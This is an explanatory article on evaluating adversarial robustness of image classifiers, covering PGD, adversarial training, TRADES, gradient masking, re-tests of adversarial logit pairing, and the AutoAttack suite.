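# Comparing adversarial robustness methods: single-paper results, standard attack suites and adaptive attacks

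## How adversarial robustness is measured and compared

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as cat, lorry or deer. An attacker can often change the predicted class by adjusting the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong.

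Ordinary training gives a network essentially no protection against adversarial attacks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) started from a network that correctly classified 94.9% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, its accuracy fell to 0.0%.

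Many papers since have proposed training methods meant to do better, but it is hard to find out which of them work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) estimates that one paper re-tests earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones. Readers therefore usually have to rely on a single-paper comparison, a table in which authors compare their own method with others and choose the baselines, attacks and training settings themselves.

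### Threat models and the two accuracies

A robustness figure is meaningless without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows about the model, what the attacker may change, and by how much. The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is measured using a norm. Most of the figures below use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets every pixel value in the picture change at once by up to 8 units on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which permits a big change in a few places. Figures measured under different norms can't sensibly be compared.

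A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. Defenders normally have to assume a white-box attack, for the same reason that cryptographers assume the enemy knows the algorithm.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that threat models that allow only small changes to an image poorly match real attackers, who can rotate the image or replace it with another. They still defend using these threat models, arguing that the definition is precise enough to test and that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail when attackers have more freedom.

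Once the threat model is fixed, each network gets two scores. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly after an attack alters them. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so one percentage point is 100 images.

### How the standard attack works

Most comparisons rest on projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker leaves the network's weights alone and looks at the loss, the number that training normally pushes down and that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input says, for every pixel at once, which direction of change would raise it. For an ℓ∞ budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

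$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $\alpha$ the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes. Each step moves every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. Then the projection Π brings any value that is more than ε from the original back to within ε. The older and much weaker fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

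The attack's settings, such as its step size, matter a great deal. With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, seven steps can move a pixel by up to 14, more than enough to take it from its original value to the edge of the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against this version of the attack. With a step size of 0.5, seven steps can move a pixel by only 3.5, less than half of the budget. If the steps are far too big, the pixel bounces between the edges of the permitted range without settling on a useful value.

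More iterations usually make an attack stronger. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% robust accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Random restarts also make an attack stronger. The attacker runs PGD from several random points inside the budget and counts the picture as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues also tested a single network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its robust accuracy was 93.2% with 40 steps and one start, 91.8% with 100 steps and one start, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

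Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, advise against judging how serious an evaluation was by its number of iterations, because with a fixed step size the loss tends to flatten out after a few iterations and hundreds more add little. It is better to double the iterations and check whether the attack breaks anything new, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. They cite one case that needed a million iterations.

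### Training for robustness

The most successful defence builds the attack into the training. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated as training goes along, and Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed pictures. In practice, PGD approximates the true maximum, and every PGD step requires another pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) needed 36 hours on 128 processor cores to train one network this way on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, compared with 7 hours using their own method.

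Their method belongs to the other large group of defences, which add a robustness regulariser to the loss: a term that makes the model's output change less when the input changes slightly. The general form is

$$\text{task loss}(x, y)\; +\; \beta \times \text{penalty}(x)$$

where the weight β sets how much clean accuracy the authors are prepared to pay. The best-known example is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

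$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\left\{\mathcal{L}(f(X), Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} \mathcal{L}(f(X), f(X'))\right\}$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises the difference between the network's output on the clean picture, $f(X)$, and its output on $X'$, the altered picture within the budget whose output differs most from $f(X)$. This second term doesn't use the correct label, whereas adversarial training always compares the attacked output with the label. Zhang and colleagues search for $X'$ with PGD, starting from a tiny random change to the clean picture because the gradient at the clean picture itself is zero.

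The reasoning behind TRADES is that robust error splits exactly into two parts: images the network misclassifies even without an attack, and images it classifies correctly but which lie within ε of a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Each term of the loss targets one part, and the second term is weighted by 1/λ. On CIFAR-10, raising this weight from 0.1 to 5.0 increased robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%, so any TRADES result in a comparison table depends on the weight used.

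The penalties that authors have tried fall mostly into these families:

- Penalties on input gradients, as Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, use, or on the Jacobian, the full table of how each logit (a class's score before conversion to a probability) responds to each pixel.
- Penalties on curvature or local non-linearity, which keep the loss close to a flat slope around each training picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' CURE and Qin and colleagues' local linearity regulariser (LLR) are examples, and *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalises a provable bound on the curvature of the whole network.
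- Penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs, such as TRADES.

An inequality from Qin and colleagues shows how the first two families relate. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at a picture x. For any allowed change δ,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta^{T}\nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$$

where γ is the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and the straight-line prediction that the gradient gives. An attacker can gain through a steep slope or through a bend. A penalty on gradients alone flattens the slope at the picture itself and leaves the bends free, and a bend is exactly what a gradient-following attack tends to miss.

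### Why an attack gives an upper bound

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value. If an attack fools the network on 54% of the test pictures, anyone can confirm those failures by running the network on the altered pictures. The measured robust accuracy is then 46%, but a better attack may succeed on some of the remaining pictures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker has to show only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists.

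A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given image alters the model's correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an image without a proof may still be safe.

Occasionally, a model's accuracy under attack is close to its proven robust accuracy. Croce and Hein re-tested one digit classifier that came with proofs of robustness for 93.32% of the MNIST test images. Its developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under their own attack, and Croce and Hein's attacks lowered that to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%. For 64 of the 10,000 test images, nobody has found either a successful attack or a proof of robustness.

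Attack results are rarely paired with proofs of robustness. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs usually require a network designed for them, that checking even a modest network can take more computing power than anyone has, and that the proofs cover only the specific images checked, not new ones. A typical comparison table therefore lists upper bounds on robustness, with no indication of how far each is above the true value.

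### Gradient masking

Upper bounds get very loose when gradients don't guide the attack to adversarial examples that exist, which is called gradient masking. Some designs cause it directly by adding randomness or a processing step with no usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

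Training can also cause gradient masking unintentionally. Qin and colleagues ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10, varying the number of PGD steps used to generate the training attacks. Networks trained with one or two steps had a clean accuracy of about 84% but a robust accuracy of 0.0% under a strong attack. With four steps, robust accuracy was 45.91%. In the networks trained with one or two steps, the loss around each image had become so jagged that one or two steps along the gradient no longer found adversarial examples, so the training loss looked fine.

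Athalye and colleagues list the warning signs, and nearly all of them are cases of a stronger attacker doing worse than a weaker one:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none;
- a larger budget brings no more successes;
- an attack with no budget at all fails to reach 100%.

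If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.5, every image can be turned into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than chance. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that nonetheless reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7.

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and more, so robust accuracy should be lower under white-box attack. A lower figure under black-box attack is therefore a warning sign. For example, Croce and Hein tested a defence by Xiao and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 79.28% and a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. Two white-box attacks reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and a third did not reduce it at all. Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses only the model's scores and random search, reduced it to 20.44%.

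Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can make a network hard to attack with gradient-based methods while leaving it just as vulnerable, which is an obvious concern for gradient penalties. Results for one such penalty are consistent with this warning. Ross and Doshi-Velez, who proposed it, reported robustness to black-box attacks that used adversarial examples transferred from other networks. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a network with the penalty on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of white-box PGD, its accuracy fell to 0%. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues chose the training settings for the penalty, which competed with their own method.

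A defence that passes the checks can still be less robust than it appears. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 44.5% accuracy for their larger CURE network under a gradient-free attack and 41.1% under PGD, so PGD was the stronger attack, as it should be. Croce and Hein later reduced the published network's accuracy to 38.50%. Careful evaluators therefore also want adaptive attacks, which are designed for one defence by someone who knows how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses these attacks.

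### Counting the worst result per image

An evaluation that uses several attacks has to combine their results, and there is a wrong way to do this. For example, a network might classify ten images correctly before any attack.

| Attack | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 7 | 50% |
| A or B, whichever succeeds | 1 to 7 | 30% |

Reporting only the better attack gives 50%, but a real attacker can try both attacks on every image, and only images 8, 9 and 10 survive. Evaluations should therefore take the worst result for each image and then average, rather than average each attack's results and report the worst average. Random restarts already do this within a single attack, and AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, does it across attacks.

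The toy numbers exaggerate the gap between the strongest single attack and the per-image worst case, which Carlini and colleagues say is often small. On the Xiao defence, robust accuracy was 18.50% under the combined attacks and 20.44% under Square Attack alone. That difference of about two points is still larger than the margin by which many papers improve on earlier results.

### How a ranking turns over

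An attack can change how methods rank if it overstates the robust accuracy of some more than others. Overstating every method by 15 points would leave the ranking intact. Suppose methods P and Q have true robust accuracies of 45% and 50%. If a paper's attack overstates P by 15 points, perhaps because P masks its gradients a little, and Q by 2, the paper will report 60% for P and 52% for Q. P will then appear 8 points better than Q when it is actually 5 points worse.

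The ranking of two defenses can reverse under a stronger attack, as it did in Qin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step attack that they label weak, adversarial training scored 56.76% and TRADES 51.63%. Under their strongest attack, which targets each wrong class in turn and counts as a success if any attempt works, adversarial training scored 48.79% and TRADES 49.48%. The order also reversed on a second, deeper network.

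The stronger attack was the right test to use, but it also favored the paper's own method, LLR, which trailed adversarial training under the weak attack and ranked first under the strong one.

### What the author of a comparison controls

The attack is the most visible choice in a robustness evaluation. Zhang and colleagues tested TRADES at two weights under several attacks. Under 20-step PGD, the heavier weight gave higher accuracy, 56.61% against 49.14%. Under an attack by Carlini and Wagner, at the settings Zhang and colleagues used, the lighter weight did better, 84.03% against 81.24%. That attack only slightly reduced the lighter-weight network's accuracy from 88.64% on clean data, so we can learn very little from the 84.03% figure. Yet a survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, lists 84.03% for TRADES in its summary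 table, alongside results for other methods under other attacks, budgets and datasets.

Authors also choose which baselines to include and which results to report for them. If a defence claimed 99% robust accuracy and later work cut it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues insist that comparisons use 80%. Zhang and colleagues did this for the defences Athalye and colleagues had broken, though including several defences near 0% makes any other method in the table look good. Sometimes a baseline is missing for an innocent reason. Qin and colleagues left TRADES out of their ImageNet comparison because they could not get competitive results with it, and they said so.

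Tuning is less visible and can matter more. Qin and colleagues retrained CURE with a smoother activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each unit of the network) and a different learning-rate schedule, which they said mattered more. Under the same strongest attack, the published CURE network scored 37.57% and the retrained one 45.43%. That gain of 7.86 points is much larger than LLR's 1.65-point lead over TRADES in that table. An author who tunes a new method for weeks but runs the old ones at their published settings can honestly report a gap of several points even if the idea behind the new method is no better.

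Reported robustness also depends on which checkpoint researchers choose. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the network, and robust accuracy can rise and fall from one to the next, so researchers must decide whether to report the last or the best. Choosing the best by its score on the test images inflates that score, and doing this only for the new method biases the comparison in its favor.

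The last factor is the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Zhang and colleagues report a spread of 0.07 to 1.17 points for their CIFAR-10 robust accuracies at different regularization weights. Under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack, TRADES beats adversarial training by 0.69 points, which is within that range.

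## Logit pairing and the settings of the attack

By early 2018 adversarial training worked on small images, but nobody had made it work on ImageNet, where earlier defences misclassified about 99% of images under strong white-box attacks. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a penalty that seemed to change this. Under perturbations of up to 16/255, their network kept 27.9% accuracy, against 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, and Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, re-tested the method and two related methods that need less computation. Both groups relied mainly on PGD, the attack Kannan and colleagues had also used, but ran it for longer, and most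 of the reported robustness disappeared.

### Three penalties on the logits

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) makes an attacked copy of each training image and penalises the distance between the logits of the original and those of the copy:

$$J(\mathbb{M},\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\,f(\tilde{x}^{(i)};\theta)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{M}$ is a minibatch, the $m$ images used in one training step, and $J$ is the usual adversarial training loss on it. The attacked copy of image $x^{(i)}$ is $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$, $f$ gives the logits, $L$ is a squared distance, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Adversarial training teaches the network to classify both a cat image and its attacked copy as cats. Kannan and colleagues also wanted it to learn that the copy resembles the original image more than it resembles other cat images. TRADES, published the following year,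 has a similar term. Kannan and colleagues computed $J$ on a mixture of clean and attacked images because this worked better for them than training on attacked images alone.

Clean logit pairing (CLP) does without the attack. It pairs up random clean images, which usually belong to different classes, and pulls their logits together:

$$J^{(\text{clean})}(\mathbb{M},\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}L\big(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\,f(x^{(i+m/2)};\theta)\big)$$

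Clean logit pairing (CLP) trains a network to give similar logits to randomly paired images, even if one shows a cat and the other a lorry, and it is not obvious why this should help. Kannan and colleagues had included CLP as a control, to see what the pairing term contributed by itself, and were surprised by its high accuracy under attack. They guessed that the network was just learning smaller logits and so becoming less confident. To test this, they tried logit squeezing (LSQ), which drops the pairs and penalises the size of the logits directly. Both methods also add Gaussian noise to the training images.

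CLP and LSQ were attractive because they required almost no extra computation, whereas adversarial training on ImageNet used 53 machines for about six days. LSQ still reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

### The ImageNet result

The 1.5% figure is for an older defence by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. Kannan and colleagues also ran adversarial training with PGD and got 3.9%, which is the fairer baseline for their penalty. Engstrom and colleagues, however, attribute the 1.5% to PGD adversarial training in their comparison table.

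Kannan and colleagues tried eight attacks and reported the lowest accuracy that any of them produced. Each attack ran for at most 10 steps and moved a pixel by at most 2/255 per step. This was enough to reach the edge of the perturbation budget, but whether an attack could find an adversarial example in 10 steps depended on the shape of the loss. Kannan and colleagues warned that they had no proof of robustness and that later attacks might do better.

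All eight attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker tries to make the network choose one particular wrong class. The evaluation used targeted attacks because ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and an attacker who can aim for any wrong class can succeed by making the network mistake one terrier for another. But as Engstrom and colleagues point out, targeted attacks are easier to resist than untargeted ones, so passing only this test is weaker evidence of robustness.

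Engstrom and colleagues used the original authors' released network and evaluation code. The code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 cut accuracy sharply. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it stopped improving. Under this attack, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned the target class 98.6% of the time. Under an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

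To see why the extra steps mattered, they plotted the loss as a surface around individual images, moving each image along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. Around an ordinary network the surface rose fairly smoothly. Around the ALP network it was sometimes bumpier, with a dip close to the original image. An attack that climbs the local slope takes longer to make progress on such a surface. It needed more steps on the ALP network for nearly every image, but at the full budget both networks' accuracy was close to 0%. This is gradient masking mild enough to overcome just by running the attack for more steps.

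They also compared the training objective with the min-max problem behind adversarial training. They write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda D\big(f(\theta,x),f(\theta,x+\delta^{*})\big)\big],\qquad \delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

where $L$ is now the classification loss and $D$ the distance between logits. They name two departures from min-max training:

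- The classification loss applies to the clean image $x$, not to the attacked one.
- The training code used targeted attacks. Instead of raising the loss for the correct class by any available route, the attacker lowered the loss for one chosen wrong class, and so the network never practised against the easiest mistake.

The attacker picks $\delta^{*}$ to raise the classification loss, but the penalty measures the distance between logits, so another allowed change may move the logits further without being penalized.

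Results from Mosbach and colleagues partly support the objection to targeted training. They trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using half clean and half attacked images and no pairing. Networks trained with attacks aimed at the least likely class reached 9.4% robust accuracy, compared with 17.9% for untargeted attacks. When all the training images were attacked, targeted training did better, at 16.3% compared with 12.5%, but the untargeted network classified only 19.6% of clean images correctly and had hardly learned the task.

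The original authors accepted Engstrom and colleagues' result but replied that the published figures came from other models, which they had not released. This objection has some merit. According to the code repository *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the re-tested network was a ResNet-v2-50 running on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images, whereas the 27.9% came from an Inception V3. Mosbach and colleagues add that the re-tested network was trained with the classification loss on clean images only, while the 2018 proposal mainly recommends combining ALP with adversarial training. The 0.6% therefore shows that one released network is not robust, but other ALP networks might be. Still, there is no longer reason to believe the 27.9%, because it rests on attacks of at most 10 steps, and even a 20-step attack had overstated the robustness of a network trained with the same penalty.

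The 3.9% baseline was also misleading, because it was too low. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports plain adversarial training on ImageNet at the same budget, with 30-step attacks during training and 128 GPUs. A ResNet-101 kept 49.7% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, and a larger ResNet-152 kept 39.2% under 2,000 steps. The networks and much else differed, so these figures can't be compared with ALP's to judge the effect of the pairing penalty. They do show that adversarial training could work on ImageNet without a pairing term, and that much of the 24-point gain in the original table came from a poorly trained baseline.

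### Searching over step sizes and restarts

Mosbach and colleagues studied more datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet) and more methods (CLP and LSQ as well as ALP). They first tried a grid of step sizes and iteration counts for PGD, then repeated the attack from many random starting points using strong settings from the grid. The perturbation budget was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets, and every result comes from 1,000 test images.

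| Dataset and network | Default PGD, one start | Larger steps and more of them, one start | The same with many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CLP | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, LSQ | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CLP | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, LSQ | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released ALP network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

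On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of size 2.55, the same settings Kannan and colleagues used. The stronger attack took 200 steps of size 50, and the last column shows the results of repeating it 10,000 times. On the other two datasets, the default attack took 10 steps of size 2, and the stronger attack took 400 steps of size 4 with 100 restarts.

A step of 50 is large for a budget of 76.5, and on a smooth loss surface the attack would probably overshoot. On a surface full of small peaks, an attack with a small step climbs the nearest peak and gets stuck there, while a larger step can carry it off the peak. No step size is right for every network, so they recommend the grid search.

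Restarts help for a similar reason. If one random start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example for some image, a single run will almost certainly fail, and the evaluator will record the image as robust. With 10,000 independent runs, the chance that all of them fail is $0.999^{10000}$, about 1 in 20,000. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual MNIST images under CLP, and for some images only a few runs exceeded the threshold they marked, −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Above that loss the image is misclassified, because the network gives the correct class a probability below one tenth and, with ten classes, some wrong class must have a higher one.

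Ten thousand runs of 200 steps require up to two million gradient computations for one small image of a digit, compared with 40 for the default attack.

The row for adversarial training gives the others a point of comparison. The stronger attack lowered LSQ's score by 65.6 points and adversarial training's by 7.2, so the default settings had overstated LSQ's robustness by about nine times as much. LSQ had looked like a faster method that was somewhat less robust, but under the stronger attack it has hardly any robustness.

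Kannan and colleagues never released any CLP or LSQ models, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. Their LSQ model for MNIST was evidently an imperfect copy, since it scored 70.6% under the default attack where the original had scored 86.4%. But its fall to 5.0% leaves little reason to expect that the missing 16 points were real robustness, and anyone who claims they were now has to show it. The ALP row doesn't have this problem because Mosbach and colleagues tested the original network, which Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet.

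### What a single black-box attack missed

Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates a slope from how the outputs change under many small random changes to the image. With one start, it reduced robust accuracy on MNIST to 44.8% for CLP and 54.1% for LSQ. Both figures are well below those for default PGD, which is a common warning sign of gradient masking. But an evaluator who stopped there would have reported 54% robust accuracy for LSQ when the true value was at most 5%. SPSA doesn't use the network's own gradients, but it still climbs an estimated slope, so the same small peaks in the loss can trap it.

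Other black-box attacks vary widely in strength on these networks. Mosbach and colleagues published their models in the code repository *evaluating logit pairing methods* and asked other researchers for attacks that could break them with less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) responded by testing the random-search attack it introduced under that name. On MNIST, one run of at most 20,000 queries per image reduced accuracy to 6.1% for CLP and 2.6% for LSQ. The LSQ figure is lower than PGD achieved with 10,000 restarts. Two older black-box attacks were much weaker. Bandits left the two networks at 33.3% and 37.3%, and SignHunter left them at 62.1% and 65.7%, close to the results of default PGD. On CIFAR-10, PGD with restarts was stronger than Square Attack against LSQ, reducing accuracy to 1.7% compared with 7.2%. A paper's claim that a defence also withstood "a black-box attack" therefore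 means little unless the reader knows which attack was used.

### Why small logits can look like robustness

Shrinking the logits can't by itself make a network robust. Dividing every logit by ten leaves the largest one the largest, so each image keeps its predicted class and every adversarial example still works. A formula from Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, makes the point precisely. If the logits changed in straight lines as the pixels changed, the smallest ℓ∞ change that turns correct class $y$ into wrong class $\bar{y}$ would be

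$$\epsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_{\bar y}}{\lVert\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_{\bar y}\rVert_1}$$

The distance from an input to the decision boundary can be estimated by dividing the correct class's lead in logits by the rate at which small changes to the input can reduce that lead. Scaling the logits changes both quantities by the same factor, so the estimate stays the same. A logit squeezing penalty therefore helps only if training with it shrinks the gradients by a larger factor than it shrinks the lead.

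Shafahi and colleagues argue that this does happen when the training images also carry Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 they report about 50% accuracy under white-box iterative attacks for networks trained with squeezing and with label smoothing (a related method that trains the network to be less than fully certain of the correct class), and about 47% for adversarial training. This doesn't strictly contradict the 1.7% that Mosbach and colleagues found for LSQ, because Mosbach and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255 and Shafahi and colleagues allowed 8/255. But the formula relies on the surface being nearly straight, which the loss plots for CLP and LSQ call into question.

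A network trained with label smoothing can look robust until the attack runs for many steps. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images with label smoothing alone. Its accuracy was 41.7% under 10 steps of PGD, 34.4% under 20 steps and 7.2% under 1,000. At 10 steps, it and an adversarially trained network were less than five points apart, but the latter's accuracy barely changed between 20 steps (45.3%) and 1,000 (45.2%).

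### What survives of adversarial logit pairing

CLP and LSQ failed the re-tests. ALP is harder to judge because it trains against real attacks, and Mosbach and colleagues found that it may add some robustness when combined with adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack for networks trained with either half or all of the images attacked.

| Dataset | Half attacked, without ALP | Half attacked, with ALP | All attacked, without ALP | All attacked, with ALP |
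|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

When half the training images are attacked, ALP helps on all three datasets. The gain on CIFAR-10 is 32 images in 1,000, which is probably more than chance in the choice of test images would produce, though a second training run might change it. When all the training images are attacked, the benefit disappears. On Tiny ImageNet, ALP then gains only two images and lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points. If the attack targets the least likely class instead of a random one, ALP does worse than training without it, 19.7% against 21.8%. On MNIST, also with all training images attacked, ALP did better under the default attack, 96.6% to 95.2%, but worse under the strong attack. The pairing term may make up for the attacked images that mixed training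 leaves out. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even the remaining gain is real robustness or only a loss surface that is harder to attack.

Summers and Dinneen report the strongest evidence for the penalty. They trained on attacked images only, with a CIFAR-10 budget of roughly 8/255. Against 1,000 steps of PGD, ALP scored 48.3% and adversarial training 45.2%, a clear gain where Mosbach and colleagues found none at twice the budget. Under SPSA the scores were 46.1% and 45.4%, a difference of seven images in a sample of 1,000. Summers and Dinneen conclude that ALP probably masks gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD don't reveal, but that some of the gain is genuine. Given how much SPSA missed on MNIST, the remaining 0.7 points are weak evidence of a genuine gain.

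They also asked where the gain comes from. For logits $a$ on the clean image and $b$ on the attacked one, the pairing penalty expands to

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2-2a^{T}b+\lVert b\rVert^2$$

Only the middle term rewards similarity. The other two penalise large logits, so ALP includes logit squeezing. In the experiments, ALP cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding plain squeezing to adversarial training produced slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under 10-step PGD, and adding it to ALP made the results worse. At least half of the original gain therefore seems to have little to do with training the network to produce similar logits for an image and its attacked copy.

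Researchers still use logit pairing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, found that ALP raised robustness but lowered clean accuracy on a toy dataset of two concentric circles. They replaced it with a normalised version that compares the relative sizes of the logits, so shrinking the logits should do less to lower the loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) extends an existing adversarial training method with a term that pulls together the logits for clean and attacked inputs.

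## AutoAttack and the re-testing of 49 published models

Mosbach and colleagues had to search over step sizes and restart PGD up to 10,000 times per image to show how little protection logit pairing gave. Few authors test their own method that thoroughly, let alone every baseline in a table. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a suite that runs four attacks with the same settings on every network, so it needs no tuning. They ran it on 49 published networks, and for 48 of them it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. Some of those papers had tried to follow the evaluation guidelines of Carlini and colleagues. Croce and Hein think the guidelines weren't enough because the attacks still had to be tuned for each new defence, and it is easy to tune them badly.

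Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and differ only in the loss they maximize. The others are FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the predicted class changes, and Square Attack, the random search that had already broken CLP and LSQ.

### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD takes steps of the same size from start to finish, and the best size varies from network to network. Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with very large steps and halves them when progress stalls. For an ℓ∞ budget, each iteration computes

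$$z^{(k+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+\eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

where $f$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, $\eta^{(k)}$ the current step size and Π the projection back into the budget. The point $z^{(k+1)}$ is where ordinary PGD would go next. APGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. This momentum steadies the attack while the steps are large. The starting step is 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its permitted range to the other.

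APGD decides whether to halve the step at checkpoints, which depend only on the total number of iterations. With 100 iterations they come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early gaps are long so that the attack can explore the whole budget before it settles on one region. At a checkpoint it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
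- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since.

In the first 22 iterations, then, at least 17 steps must raise the loss for the first condition to leave the step size unchanged. The second condition catches cycles, because an attack that raises the loss for three steps and returns to its starting point on the fourth has made no overall progress, even though 75% of its steps raised the loss.

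When APGD halves the step, it also returns to the best point it has found so far, because a finer search is most useful there. With ε = 8/255, the step can shrink from 16/255 to 0.125/255 by the last few iterations. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

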